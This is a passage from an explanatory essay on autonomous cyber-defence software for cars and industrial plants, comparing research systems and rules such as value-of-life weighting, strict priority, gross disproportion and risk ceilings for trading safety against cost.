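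A simple correction would multiply the impact by the probability that the alarm is real. If an attack's impact is 210 and 9% of alarms are real, the expected impact is about 19. A response costing 100 passes REACT's test but fails the corrected one.

The software also changes its scores and weights after each response. If the detector still finds the attack under way, the software lowers every benefit score for that response by one grade, for example from 100 to 10. If the response worked, the software multiplies the weights by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 so that an attacker cannot predict its next move. This is a sensible aim, since attackers can exploit a response they can foresee. But if the software draws a separate factor for each weight, the value of money relative to safety could rise by half after a single success, and the system would no longer be using any figure its owner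 had agreed with a regulator. Varying the choice between equally safe responses would be a better way to confuse an attacker.

### What the car tests showed

Hamad and colleagues ran REACT on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer with a processor similar to those in cars, and tested it on two attacks. In the first, images fooled the front camera of a car travelling at 70 km/h on a rural road and altered the car's acceleration. The second was a data leak from the entertainment system of a stationary car, based on a real attack in which a leak was the first step towards more important systems.

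The slowest of the three methods took 30 milliseconds on average to choose a response, and all three used less than 20 megabytes of memory. A car at 110 km/h travels about a metre in 30 milliseconds, so the choice itself is fast enough. The test did not include the time needed to detect the attack or to carry out the response.

For the camera attack, the highest-benefit method chose safe mode. The researchers then repeated the test at other speeds, with these results:

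| Attack | Impact at 0 km/h | Impact at 50 km/h | Impact at 100 km/h |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Camera | 200 | 210 | 300 |
| Data leak | 120 | 130 | 220 |

The impact rose with speed as intended, but this did not change the response that any of the three methods selected. REACT would therefore put the car into safe mode at 100 km/h just as it would at a standstill. The paper does not specify whether safe mode would slow the car, stop it or hand control to the driver, and at that speed the difference could be fatal. Hamad and colleagues attribute the result to the high impact scores of both attacks and suggest adjusting the weights so that speed counts for more. This would still leave speed out of the cost of the response, which is the more basic problem.

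Another odd result in the table is that a data leak at 100 km/h scores 220, more than an attack on the acceleration at 50 km/h. The formula adds points for speed whatever the attack does, even though speed does not make stolen data more valuable. Some increase may be reasonable, because a leak that leads to an attack on the brakes is more dangerous in a fast car. But multiplying the safety score by a factor for speed would fit the physics better than adding points to the total.

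The tests show that a cheap computer can do the arithmetic in time, but they don't show that the chosen responses are safe, because the researchers had not yet built the parts that would carry out those responses and the tests did not involve a car.

### The KTH water tanks

REACT receives a description of the attack and assumes it is accurate. In a factory, though, the defence software usually has to estimate how far an intruder has got. *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026), the KTH study, concentrates on that problem. Its agent, mentioned earlier, uses six packet counts to decide whether to reboot an industrial process.

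Their network consists of software copies of three supervisory computers, two programmable controllers and two water tanks. The attacker starts in the office network and tries to tamper with the tanks. Each supervisory computer can be in one of five conditions: the attacker has not found it, has found it, has scanned it, has broken into it, or has learned from it how to control the tanks. Each tank is either normal or corrupted. Together with the attacker's latest move, this gives 7,500 possible states, none of which the defence software can observe directly.

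The agent therefore keeps a probability, which engineers call a belief, for each condition and updates it every 30 seconds from the latest traffic. For example, the agent might put the chance that an attacker controls a workstation at 10%, then see traffic that is three times as likely if the attacker is there. By Bayes' rule, the probability rises to 25%, which is (0.1 × 3) / (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1). The agent also allows for what the attacker and the defence may have done since the last update. An exact calculation across all 7,500 states would take too long, so the agent keeps and updates 500 guesses about the state of the network. If a tank is corrupted in 150 of the 500 guesses, the agent puts the probability at 30%.

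The method depends on knowing the attacker's strategy, which a real intruder will not reveal. As Pogorelec points out, the agent updates its guesses with a model that includes that strategy. The researchers also had too little data to learn how traffic varies with every state and response. They collected 40,000 half-minute periods but estimated that they needed about 100 million, so they learned only how traffic varies with the attacker's latest action.

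Every 30 seconds the software adds up a cost. The figures have no units:

| Condition or action | Cost |
|---|---:|
| Supervisory computer scanned | 0.2 |
| Supervisory computer broken into | 1.5 |
| Attacker has learned to control the tanks from it | 3.5 |
| Tank corrupted | 10 |
| Reset one supervisory computer | 2 |
| Reset one tank process | 3 |
| Reset everything | 12 |

Le and Stadler write that the high cost of a corrupted tank gives priority to the safety of the physical process. That priority is limited, because the table counts one corrupted tank as equal to five resets of a supervisory computer. The model doesn't include the water level, so the table treats a slightly overfull tank the same as one about to flood an occupied room. For the same reason, it gives a reset a cost of 3 whether the tank is half full or nearly overflowing.

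The agent learned by trial and error in a simulation. Each training run covered 50,000 attacks of 100 periods each, equivalent to almost five years of operation. The agent reached a stable strategy in about an hour on a laptop processor. It faced three kinds of attacker: one that went straight for the tanks, one that explored the network first, and one that avoided any component the defence had recently reset.

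In the simulation, the agent that tracked probabilities had lower costs than two versions that learned directly from recent traffic. It also beat a simple threshold rule and did nearly as well as an agent that could see everything the attacker did. Of the two versions without probabilities, the one given four periods of traffic tended to do worse than the one given only the latest. The researchers then moved the trained agents to the emulated network, where real software exchanged real messages, and ran 20 attacks of each kind. The agent that tracked probabilities again did best of the three, but its costs were higher than in the simulation.

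Le and Stadler expected that gap because they had trained the agent on a simplified model in which actions take effect at once and everyone moves in step. In practice, a reset takes time, and an attacker does not wait for it to finish. The gap would probably be wider in a physical plant, because the emulated tanks were also software. The agent's advantage over the threshold rule, a much simpler method, was measured only in simulation, so it is uncertain how much of that advantage would remain outside simulation.

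### How the costs set a threshold

The threshold rule lets an auditor see exactly what the cost table implies. For each tank, the software multiplies the probability of corruption by the cost of corruption, which is 10. It resets the tank if the result exceeds the cost of a reset, which is 3. It therefore resets a tank when the probability of corruption is above 30%.

If somebody raises the cost of corruption to 100 because people could get hurt, the threshold falls to 3%. In general, it equals the cost of the response divided by the cost of the harm. The last column below gives the number of needless resets for every justified one if the software acts right at the threshold:

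| Cost of a corrupted tank | Reset when the probability passes | Needless resets per justified one |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 30% | 2.3 |
| 30 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 3% | 32 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 332 |

Whoever sets the cost of corruption therefore also decides how many needless interruptions to the plant are acceptable. Most managers could say whether they would accept 32 needless resets to catch one attack, but few would know whether the cost of corruption should be set at 10 or 100. An owner could therefore start with the acceptable number of resets and work back to the cost.

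The software scores resetting a supervisory computer at 2 and a break-in at only 1.5, so under the threshold rule it will not reset the computer just because an attacker is inside. Even when the break-in is certain, it acts only if there is more than a 25% chance that the attacker has also learned to control the tanks. Some owners might accept this to avoid interruptions, but most would want to know about it.

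One weakness of the rule is that it compares the cost of a reset with the cost of a single half-minute period of corruption, although a corrupted tank adds 10 to the total cost every period until somebody resets it. The trained agent learned from total costs over 50 minutes, so it could account for this, which probably explains part of its advantage.

Both methods assume that a reset does not hurt anyone. If it can, raising the weight on injury no longer drives the threshold towards zero. The chemical plant in the previous section had a shutdown that cost £200,000 and killed someone one time in 10,000, while an attack cost £5m and killed someone one time in 100. If a death counts for V pounds, the plant should shut down when:

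p × (5,000,000 + V/100) > 200,000 + V/10,000

The threshold is 4% when V is zero and 2.5% when V is £500m. However large V becomes, the threshold never falls below 1%, because below that point the shutdown is more likely to kill someone than the attack is. Software that leaves out the risk of deaths from the shutdown, as both REACT and the KTH agent do, would shut the plant down more readily as its owner placed a higher value on life, and beyond a certain point the extra shutdowns would kill more people than they saved.

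Le and Stadler acknowledge that their work "does not consider operational safety", which would limit what the defence may do. They leave operational safety and a test on industrial equipment to future work.

### Hard constraints

A designer can also forbid dangerous actions, whatever their score. In software that learns, designers usually do this with a shield, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as a module that modifies or rejects unsafe actions before they take effect.

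A shield differs from a limit on average harm, which is common in research and easily mistaken for a shield. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) sets a limit on each kind of cost and looks for the best strategy whose expected costs stay within those limits. During training, the method turns each limit into a weight, which rises when the software exceeds the limit. The method therefore still uses weights, but an algorithm sets them. A strategy can meet an average limit by being harmless on most days and dangerous on a few, so the paper reports how often its software broke the limits and does not claim to guarantee that it will stay within them.

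In *BALLAST*, Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues (2026) rejected limits on averages because a single excursion outside the safe range can damage equipment. Their system protects a water treatment plant by changing its computers' network addresses, which makes an attacker's map of the network out of date. The change can disrupt the plant if a command to a valve or pump gets lost.

Before BALLAST makes a change, a digital twin (a computer model of the plant) predicts how the process would react. If the predicted values fall outside the safe range, the shield blocks the change. The range comes from the plant's documented alarm limits: 500 to 800 mm of water in one tank, 800 to 1,000 mm in another, and a pH between 6.75 and 7.25. The plant's engineers decided what counts as dangerous when they set these limits, so nobody has to assign a monetary value to a change in water level. A regulator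 can read the limits without understanding the learning software.

In 50 runs based on a water treatment testbed, BALLAST cut the success of an attacker's network scans by 85% and never left the safe range. The closest comparable system, which also learned by trial and error but had no shield, left it five times. BALLAST's result is encouraging, but the researchers report that 50 runs without a violation are still compatible with a true rate of up to 5.8% per run. A city would not accept that rate for its drinking water. The shield also depends on the accuracy of the twin's predictions. The researchers assume that an attacker cannot alter the installed model, and they check its forecasts against a separate calculation of the water flowing in and out.

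BALLAST faces an easier choice than REACT or the KTH agent because it changes addresses as a precaution, not in response to a detected attack, and can wait if a change looks unsafe. Ghanem (2026), in *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks*, applies the same idea to responses. His software learns from a score that includes a large penalty for unsafe actions, but he does not rely on the penalty, because "a reward shaped to discourage unsafe actions is not a circuit that prevents them". A separate shield checks whether each proposed action meets the plant's constraints, has the required approvals and could be reversed by staff. If the action fails these checks, the software leaves its defences as they are or only increases passive monitoring.

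Ghanem tested the design in a simulated factory with 74 devices. The constraints ruled out scanning fragile controllers, changing the logic of the safety system, and blocking critical traffic without approval. Across 1,000 simulated attacks, the intruder affected the physical process 24.7% of the time against ordinary fixed defences, 7.1% against fixed if-then rules that adapted to the attack, and 3.3% against the learning software. All three defences obeyed the same constraints, so defence could still improve considerably with the most dangerous actions forbidden. The simulation did not measure injuries.

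The fallback action is the weak point of this design for a car or a chemical reactor. Leaving things as they are is safe if the shield has blocked an unnecessary change of address, but not if an attacker already controls the brakes, because the shield limits only the software's actions, not the attacker's. If the physical system has a reliable safe state, the designer can make that the fallback. A car in the middle lane of a motorway has none, so a constraint against any action that might kill would forbid every option, and the software would again have to rank the dangers.

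## Rules for weighing lives against money

Even if dangerous actions are forbidden, a rule is still needed to decide how much money an owner should lose to avert a small chance of a death. Governments, courts and regulators already use four such rules in other fields. A weighted sum converts deaths into money, adds the financial losses and picks the response with the lowest total. Strict priority puts any reduction in risk to life ahead of any saving of money. Gross disproportion, a British legal test, requires a safety measure unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes. A ceiling on individual risk keeps each person's chance of dying below a fixed level whatever the cost, and cost matters only below that level. None of these rules was designed for cyber defence, and they produce very different results there.

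### The cost per life at one plant

A hypothetical chemical plant has ten workers and a detector that raises 11.5 alarms a year, one of them real, as in the earlier false-alarm example. Ignoring the real attack would lead to 0.02 expected deaths, for example from a 1-in-100 chance of an explosion that kills two people. Each shutdown costs £200,000 and leads to 0.0001 expected deaths, as before.

Shutting down on every alarm costs £2.3m a year. It prevents an expected 0.02 deaths a year and causes 0.00115, a net reduction of 0.01885, or about one death every 53 years.

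£2.3m ÷ 0.01885 = about £122m for each death prevented

False alarms account for most of this. With a perfect detector, the plant would shut down once a year, and each death prevented would cost about £10m.

The example leaves out the £5m financial loss that an attack caused in the earlier calculation. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, major-hazard guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), tells firms to subtract their own savings, such as not having to replace equipment, from the cost of a safety measure. If the £5m is included, shutting down on every alarm would save the owner £2.7m a year as well as reducing deaths, and would be the better choice under all four rules. An owner should check for savings like these first, because there may be no conflict between saving lives and saving money.

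### The weighted sum and official values of life

A weighted sum of deaths and financial losses needs a price for each expected death. Governments use the value of a statistical life, which British officials call the value of a prevented fatality. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay £20 for a measure that cut their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay £2m to prevent one death on average, so the value is £2m, although none of them has agreed to die for that sum.

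The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts the current value of a statistical life at $14.2m, up from $9.1m for 2012 because prices and incomes have risen. The British figures are much lower. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the cost of a fatal injury at work at £2,264,000, of which £1,694,000 is the human loss and the rest is financial costs such as lost output and medical care. The rail industry's value for 2024 was £2,467,000, according to *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (2025), a review by the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), Britain's rail regulator. RSSB, the industry's safety body, has since updated that figure, according to its *Risk and Safety Intelligence Updates*.

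| Official value | Per death prevented | Most the plant should spend a year to save 0.01885 deaths |
|---|---:|---:|
| US Department of Transportation | $14.2m | $268,000 |
| British rail industry, 2024 | £2,467,000 | £46,500 |
| HSE | £2,264,000 | £42,700 |

Shutting down on every alarm costs £2.3m, or 54 times what it is worth at HSE's value. Software that uses a weighted sum would therefore keep the plant running through a real attack. It would do so at the British values even with a perfect detector, because shutting down would still cost £10m per death prevented, more than four times those values. The American value is about £11m at $1.30 to the pound, so an American plant with a perfect detector would shut down, but only by a narrow margin. A company that runs the same software in Texas and Teesside could therefore get opposite responses to the same attack.

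The argument for this rule is that money is limited and some safety measures save far more lives than others. An owner who spent the £2.3m on measures that cost £2.264m per death prevented would prevent about one death a year instead of one every 53 years. HM Treasury's *Managing risks to the public* similarly argues that if British officials all use evidence-based values, they will do more about some risks and less about others where the benefits do not justify the cost.

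HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising proposals, uses a monetary figure for human safety. It says the figure "is not the value of a life" but of a small change in risk, and that leaving it out would give human safety a value of zero. For software, this is a good answer to the many people who object to putting any price on a life. The car system in the previous section has no term for injuries that its own responses cause, so it gives them no weight.

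The argument about better uses of the money is weaker for a private owner than for a government. A health ministry that rejects an expensive treatment can spend the money on a cheaper one, but an owner who avoids £2.3m of shutdowns will usually keep the money. The comparison holds only if the owner buys the cheaper safety measures.

HM Treasury also warns that its values are averages from population samples and are not for emergencies or rescues. It is debatable whether this rules out using them in cyber defence. Setting the weights resembles ordinary safety policy, because the owner does it months in advance, when nobody knows who will be on shift. But the software applies them during an attack, when a supervisor may know who is standing beside the vessel, and people will usually spend far more to rescue someone they can name than to reduce a statistical risk. The official values are therefore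 a reasonable guide to which protections to install, but a poor reason for software to leave a known person in danger.

The values are also uncertain. The British ones rest on a very small survey from the 1990s, and HM Treasury says that people's answers about what they would pay can be unreliable. Government bodies also value health differently. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025) notes that NICE, which assesses treatments for the National Health Service, generally values a year of healthy life at £20,000 to £30,000, while the health department uses £70,000. This uncertainty does not change the plant's answer, because the value of a life would have to be 54 times higher before shutting down on every alarm was worth its cost. In a closer case, the owner should test whether a different value would change the answer,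 as HSE recommends.

### Strict priority for life

Germany has gone furthest towards ruling out weighing lives against money. In 2016 its transport minister appointed a commission of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and industry figures, led by a former constitutional court judge, to draw up rules for self-driving cars. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) concluded that protecting human life comes first when a hazardous situation is unavoidable. Under its rules, designers must program cars to accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to a person.

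The commission's 20 rules are not binding, according to the law firm Bird & Bird in *Guidance notes on automated driving published* (2017), but two months later the government adopted an action plan to implement them. Section 1e of Germany's Road Traffic Act has since made the same priority binding, requiring vehicles with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system that puts human life first when some harm is unavoidable.

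Under strict priority, the chemical plant would shut down on all 11.5 alarms because fewer people would die. It would do so even if preventing a death cost £1bn instead of £122m.

This rule is much easier to audit than a weighted sum. An inspector only has to look for cases in which the software accepted a higher risk of death to save money. The owner cannot tilt the result by exaggerating the cost of downtime, and nobody has to defend a price on life in public after an accident. The commission knew the rule was a simplification and had doubts about cases where property damage might mean an oil spill or the collapse of a city's power grid. It adopted the rule because engineers could implement it and it would prevent the most accidents.

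Strict priority sets no limit on spending. If the plant's detector got worse and raised 190 alarms a year, shutting down every time would cost £38m a year and prevent 0.001 deaths a year, or one every thousand years. The plant would stop every other day and probably close. Above 200 alarms a year, the shutdowns would kill more people than the attack, so the rule would require the software to leave the plant running. Taken literally, strict priority would also stop the plant from ever restarting, because running it always carries some risk.

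Defenders can reply that the German commission never meant the rule to apply so widely. It confined the priority to unavoidable emergencies, accepted remaining risks where a technology does more good than harm overall, and wrote that "there is no ethical rule that always places safety before freedom". Under that narrower reading, an alarm with a 9% chance of being real may not count as an emergency. An owner could, for example, apply strict priority only when an attack is more likely than not. But the main reason for such a threshold is the cost of acting on false alarms, so whoever sets it is still weighing money against lives.

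The commission wrote that automated driving is justifiable only if conceivable hacking attacks would not do enough harm to permanently destroy public confidence in road transport. It did not explain how a car should respond when it is unclear whether an attack is happening.

### Gross disproportion

British law takes a position between these two. Employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which risk specialists usually call ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* still uses the definition that the Court of Appeal gave in *Edwards v National Coal Board* in 1949. Under it, an employer can refuse a safety measure only by showing that the money, time or trouble it requires is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would avert.

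UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a pipeline industry document that summarises HSE's view, turns this into arithmetic. An owner may reject a measure if:

Cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor

No court has set a value for the factor. ORR describes a rule of thumb that HSE proposed in 1987 to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The factor would be up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and up to 10 for high risks to the public. According to slides from a pipeline industry meeting (UKOPA, 2006), the factor is rarely more than about 30.

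The benefit of shutting the plant down on every alarm is worth £42,700 a year at HSE's value. If the owner had to spend up to 3 times the benefit, the limit would be £128,000 a year. At 10 times it would be £427,000, and even at 30 times it would be only £1.3m, so the owner could refuse to spend £2.3m.

A detector with a tenth as many false alarms would change that. The plant would have about two alarms a year, and shutting down for both would cost £410,000. The limit for a factor of 10 would rise to £448,000, because fewer shutdowns would also cause fewer deaths. A factor of 10 would therefore require the shutdowns, though a factor of 3 would not.

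The rule suits defence software because it makes the owner justify leaving people exposed, and estimates of attacks are so uncertain that the decision often depends on who bears the burden of proof. The rule also becomes stricter as the danger grows. Under the case law HSE quotes, cost carries less weight when the risk is greater, and ORR supports a higher factor where one accident could kill many people.

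The test can lead rail companies to adopt a safety measure or to reject it. Transport for London and ScotRail typically treat a cost more than three times the benefit as grossly disproportionate. *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (Godfrey and Hines, 2026), a letter from ORR a year after its review, describes decisions that Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's track, made with a new cost-benefit tool. The company decided that changing existing train protection equipment after a collision was not reasonably practicable, but it went ahead with better management of trackside vegetation after two other accidents.

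One complaint about the rule, that it only hides the price of a life, is correct as arithmetic. Multiplying £2.264m by 10 gives a price of £22.6m, and software that uses it will make the same choices as a weighted sum with that weight. The legal process adds safeguards, because ORR expects companies to start from established good practice, to use cost-benefit analysis only for novel or complex cases, and never to make it their sole argument. Software that runs the calculation in milliseconds has none of these safeguards unless somebody provides them beforehand.

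Vagueness is a more practical difficulty. ORR found that few rail operators had a standard ratio and that most wanted to decide each case on its merits. Defence software cannot decide that way, so its owner has to choose the ratio beforehand and record the reason. Otherwise the owner could pick a ratio of 2 or 10 to get the answer it wanted.

In Britain, ORR advises companies to judge whether a safeguard's cost is disproportionate for each activity that could cause harm, not across all similar equipment. The owner of 10,000 cars therefore cannot reject a £50 safeguard just because fitting the whole fleet would cost £500,000. According to ORR's review, companies may not legally offset one risk against another, though HSE lets them subtract the risks a measure transfers if those risks arise from the same hazard. Subtracting the deaths caused by shutdowns seems consistent with this, but the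 owner would also have to make shutdowns as safe as is reasonably practicable.

### A ceiling on individual risk

The other three rules depend on total deaths, not on how the risk is shared. If 1,000 people equally share a risk of 0.02 expected deaths a year, each has a 1-in-50,000 chance of being killed in a given year. At the invented plant only ten workers share that risk, so each has a 1-in-500 chance.

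British safety guidance divides risks into three bands. The UKOPA slides label them, from top to bottom, unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable, and HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* includes a section on where the limits lie. An owner must reduce an unacceptable risk whatever the cost. In the tolerable band, the owner must reduce the risk further unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

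Suppose the ceiling on a worker's risk of death is 1 in 1,000 a year. The plant's workers face twice that risk, so the owner has to reduce it. Shutting down on every alarm would cut each worker's risk to about 1 in 8,700. If no other remedy were available, the owner would have to pay the £2.3m or stop running the plant.

A ceiling on individual risk limits the danger to each person, however much money a greater risk would save. Under a weighted sum, a large enough saving can justify any risk to one person, which a worker beside a dangerous vessel may reasonably refuse to accept. The ceiling also leaves the owner free to find a remedy other than a shutdown, such as a second mechanical relief valve, which might bring the risk below 1 in 1,000 for much less than £2.3m a year.

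The rule is easy to evade, though. If the owner rotates 40 workers through the same ten jobs, each worker's risk falls to 1 in 2,000 and the ceiling no longer applies, but just as many people die. The owner could also assume fewer attacks. With one attack every ten years instead of one a year, each worker's risk is 1 in 5,000, and nobody has reliable figures to dispute the assumption. Applying gross disproportion below the ceiling, as the British approach does, deals with the first problem, because rotating workers doesn't change the expected number of deaths. The second needs an auditor to check the attack rate. The auditor should also check that the owner has added up all the dangers each worker faces, since a 1-in-2,000 risk from ordinary accidents is already half the ceiling.

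### Adding a cheaper response

So far the software could only shut the plant down or do nothing. Suppose it can also isolate the control network while the operators run the process by hand. Each isolation costs £6,000 in overtime and lost output. It prevents three-quarters of the deaths an attack would cause but adds 0.00002 expected deaths.

| Response to every alarm | Cost a year | Expected deaths a year | Risk to each worker |
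|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Do nothing | £0 | 0.02 | 1 in 500 |
| Isolate the network | £69,000 | 0.0052 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Shut down | £2.3m | 0.0012 | 1 in 8,700 |

Isolation prevents a death for about £4.7m, compared with £122m for a shutdown. The new option changes the answer under most of the rules:

| Rule | Without isolation | With isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, HSE value | Do nothing | Do nothing |
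| Weighted sum, US value | Do nothing | Isolate |
| Strict priority | Shut down | Shut down |
| Gross disproportion, factor of 3 or 10 | Do nothing | Isolate |
| Ceiling of 1 in 1,000, then gross disproportion | Shut down | Isolate |

The ceiling and the gross disproportion test led to opposite decisions before, but now lead to the same one. Adding one cheaper response did more to resolve the conflict than any plausible change to the value of a life would have. ORR describes a similar choice at Nexus, which runs the metro in Tyne and Wear. Re-engineering its escalators would have been grossly disproportionate because most accidents were minor. Nexus instead paid for a campaign aimed at the passengers most likely to fall.

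A shutdown should now be compared with isolation rather than with doing nothing. Shutting down instead of isolating costs another £2.23m a year and prevents another 0.004 deaths, or about £550m per death prevented. A rule that gives lives strict priority over money would still require the shutdown. An owner who reported only the average cost of £122m per death prevented would understate the cost of preventing these additional deaths.

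The result depends on how well isolation works. If it prevented less than about half the deaths, the workers' risk would stay above 1 in 1,000, and the ceiling would again require a shutdown. Engineers can test how effective isolation is, so an owner's effort is better spent on that than on working out the exact price of a life.

### Deaths caused by lost services and lost money

All these figures exclude effects outside the plant. Suppose the plant makes oxygen for hospitals, and each shutdown has a 1-in-500 chance of causing a patient's death. Shutting down on all 11.5 alarms would cause 0.023 deaths outside the plant and prevent only 0.019 inside it. The break-even point is a risk of about 1 in 600 per shutdown.

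Giving lives strict priority over money works in this case if the owner counts the patients, because the software then compares lives with lives and leaves the plant running. It fails if the designers record an interrupted supply as a financial loss. The German commission had the same worry about the power grid, and acknowledged that nobody can consistently minimise injuries without considering those that might follow from damage to property.

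The ceiling works badly for the oxygen plant. Each worker's risk is above 1 in 1,000, while each patient's is tiny because the risk is spread across thousands of patients. In the version without isolation, the owner would have to shut down the plant to protect ten workers, even though more patients would die as a result. A ceiling therefore works only alongside a count of total deaths. Where the two conflict, the owner needs to make the plant safer or arrange a backup supply, because adjusting the software will not solve the problem.

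Spending money can also cause deaths if the money would otherwise have protected people. If every £122m taken from elsewhere leads to one death, the shutdowns save no lives on balance. That is quite plausible for a city water utility with a fixed budget, which might take the money from pipe replacement. It is less plausible for a profitable company that would otherwise pay the money out as a dividend.

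Owners could abuse the argument that financial losses cause deaths indirectly, because almost any saving might prevent a death somewhere. They should count indirect deaths only when they can explain how those deaths would happen and give evidence for the estimate. If a hospital's oxygen supply is at risk, for example, they need to know how many patients depend on it and how long the reserve lasts. A general claim that higher costs are bad for society is not enough to outweigh a measured danger to a worker.

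### Risk to people who gain nothing

The plant's owner keeps all the money saved by not shutting down, while the workers and neighbours bear the risk. HSE puts the cost of a workplace death at £2,264,000. The employer bears £111,200 of this, about 5%, and the victim and their family bear just over £2m. An owner that counted only its own expected losses would therefore value a death at about a twentieth of the official figure.

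Multiplying a neighbour's risk by the full £2.264m corrects the price put on that risk but does not make the arrangement fair. Workers at least receive wages and may know the dangers. A neighbour may get nothing from the plant, and the calculation does not require the owner to compensate them out of the money saved.

Defenders of the weighted sum can point out that everyone imposes small risks on others, for instance by driving, and that a rule can be fair if everybody benefits from it over time. The German commission argued similarly that programming cars to minimise the number of victims could be justified if this reduced the risk to every road user equally. It compared this to vaccination, which harms a few people nobody can identify beforehand. The argument does not cover someone who lives near a chemical plant and bears its risk but gets no share of the savings.

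The commission was stricter about people outside the activity. It said that those who create a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who are not involved in it, and that nobody may offset one victim against another. It could not agree on what to do when several people are already in danger and the only choice is how many to save. Applied to a chemical plant, its position would rule out some responses that reduce total deaths. It would forbid venting a vessel to protect ten workers if this sent toxic gas towards a single house, even if venting lowered the expected number of deaths.

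British practice gives the public only partial protection. The Sizewell factor is up to 10 for high public risks, compared with 3 for workers, but only 2 for low public risks, so a neighbour at low risk gets less protection than an employee. An owner could correct this by setting a stricter risk ceiling for neighbours than for workers, such as 1 in 10,000, and a disproportion factor at least as high for neighbours as for workers. The software would then need separate estimates for people on and off the site, which neither of the two research systems in the previous section produces.

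## Who should set the rule

At the chemical plant in the previous section, isolating the control network costs £69,000 a year and prevents deaths valued at about £33,400, using the British workplace value. Under the gross disproportion test, the most an owner has to pay is that benefit multiplied by a chosen factor. If the owner may choose a factor of 2, the limit is about £67,000 and the owner can refuse to pay. If a regulator insists on a factor of 3, the limit rises to about £100,000 and the owner has to pay. The engineering estimates are the same in both cases, so the result depends on who picks the factor.

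Researchers appear to have published little on who should set the rule for autonomous cyber-defence systems. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) write in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* that even the broader problem of matching these systems to human priorities has had limited attention. Most of the useful evidence comes from driverless cars and power grids.

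### Who decides at present

On office networks, the decision mostly belongs to security staff. *BlueSTAR* (2026) notes that security teams script their responses in playbooks, but human analysts still judge which alerts are real and choose the best remedy. Security centres also have policies that limit what software may do, and *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024) calls for more research on which automated actions those policies would permit.

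Once software chooses the remedy, the analyst's judgement has to go into its settings beforehand. Yazdinejad and colleagues say this shifts authority from the moment of action to the design stage. They want operators to document the system's limits, and expect operators and regulators to set the risk tolerances. They do not discuss who should decide how much money a risk to life is worth.

Settings can also change after installation. Mujtaba and colleagues start with an agent that has already learned to defend a network, then add a second set of preferences that favours whatever the operator cares about most. The software mixes the two:

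Chance of an action = (1 − α) × trained agent's chance + α × chance under the operator's priorities

Suppose the trained agent would restore a server 20% of the time on its own, and 90% of the time if it followed the operator's priorities. With α at 0.5, which weights the two equally, the software restores the server 55% of the time. In the adaptive version, the software itself shifts control between the trained agent and the operator's priorities as an attack develops.

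Mujtaba and colleagues tested this on simulated networks of 16 to 61 computers. The priorities were the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and services, and the researchers suggest that the method could extend to financial cost. The method avoids retraining, but the priorities in force during an attack may differ from those a regulator approved months earlier. Whoever has authority over the rule therefore also needs authority over α, including how far the software may change it.

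### Seven candidates

The table gives a rough judgement of each candidate for a typical plant, vehicle fleet or city service.

| Candidate | Knowledge | Conflict of interest | Legitimacy | Keeping the rule current | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer or vendor | Software well, site poorly | Wants sales, fears blame | Weak | Quick, for all customers at once | Mainly to customers |
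| Owner | Site well, software less well | Keeps the savings | Strong over its own money, weak over others' safety | Quick | To regulators, courts and investors |
| Security staff | Attacks well, physical process poorly | Judged on intrusions | Weak | Quickest | To the owner |
| Safety engineers | Physical process well, attacks poorly | Paid by the owner | Weak | Moderate | To the owner, sometimes a professional body |
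| Regulator or legislature | General, little about each site | Open to lobbying | Strong | Slow | To courts and voters |
| Individual user | Little | Favours own safety | Strong over own risk only | Seldom revisits a setting | Unclear |
| People exposed to the risk | Local consequences | Pay little for precautions | Strong over own risk | Slow to consult | Little |

The best argument for letting the vendor set the rule is that it often will anyway. A small water utility may have nobody who can judge the weights, so it will keep the ones that came with the product. Milford, Elger and Shaw (2025), in *‘That’s just weird’*, interviewed 46 specialists in self-driving cars, 33 of whom had direct experience of developing them. Sixteen interviewees volunteered that a car's fatal decisions come from outside it, often from its designers. The interviewees were not a random sample, so the study does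 not show how common this view is, but the view does describe how such software works.

The main objection to letting the vendor set the rule is that it does not know who is standing beside the vessel. Its default could also be too lax, because it loses customers if its product stops production too often, or too strict, because it gets the blame if an attack succeeds while the customer pays for the shutdowns. After an incident, it may be hard to find out who chose the default. One specialist in the interviews doubted that anyone could trace a self-driving car's decision to an ethics committee or to its programmer.

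An owner knows how many people work in each building, how long its customers can manage without supply and whether a crew can run the process by hand. It can also correct a bad setting the same day. But it keeps the money that a laxer rule saves, while other people bear most of the risk. Even a conscientious owner will feel pressure to relax the rule if its competitors accept more risk and charge less.

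Security staff see new methods of attack first, which is a good reason to let them adjust the detector, but not to let them decide how much weight injuries get. In the car system REACT, security experts set the weights, and there is no term for injuries caused by the system's own responses. A safety engineer would probably have noticed that omission.

Safety engineers know what hurts people and have already written much of it down, for example in the alarm limits that the water-treatment system BALLAST uses. But in their estimates they usually assume that equipment fails by accident, and knowing the pressure at which a vessel bursts is not enough to decide how much production to give up to prevent a burst. The two groups tend to miss different things, so an owner should ask both to approve the settings. This costs little, but it does not make either group independent of the owner.

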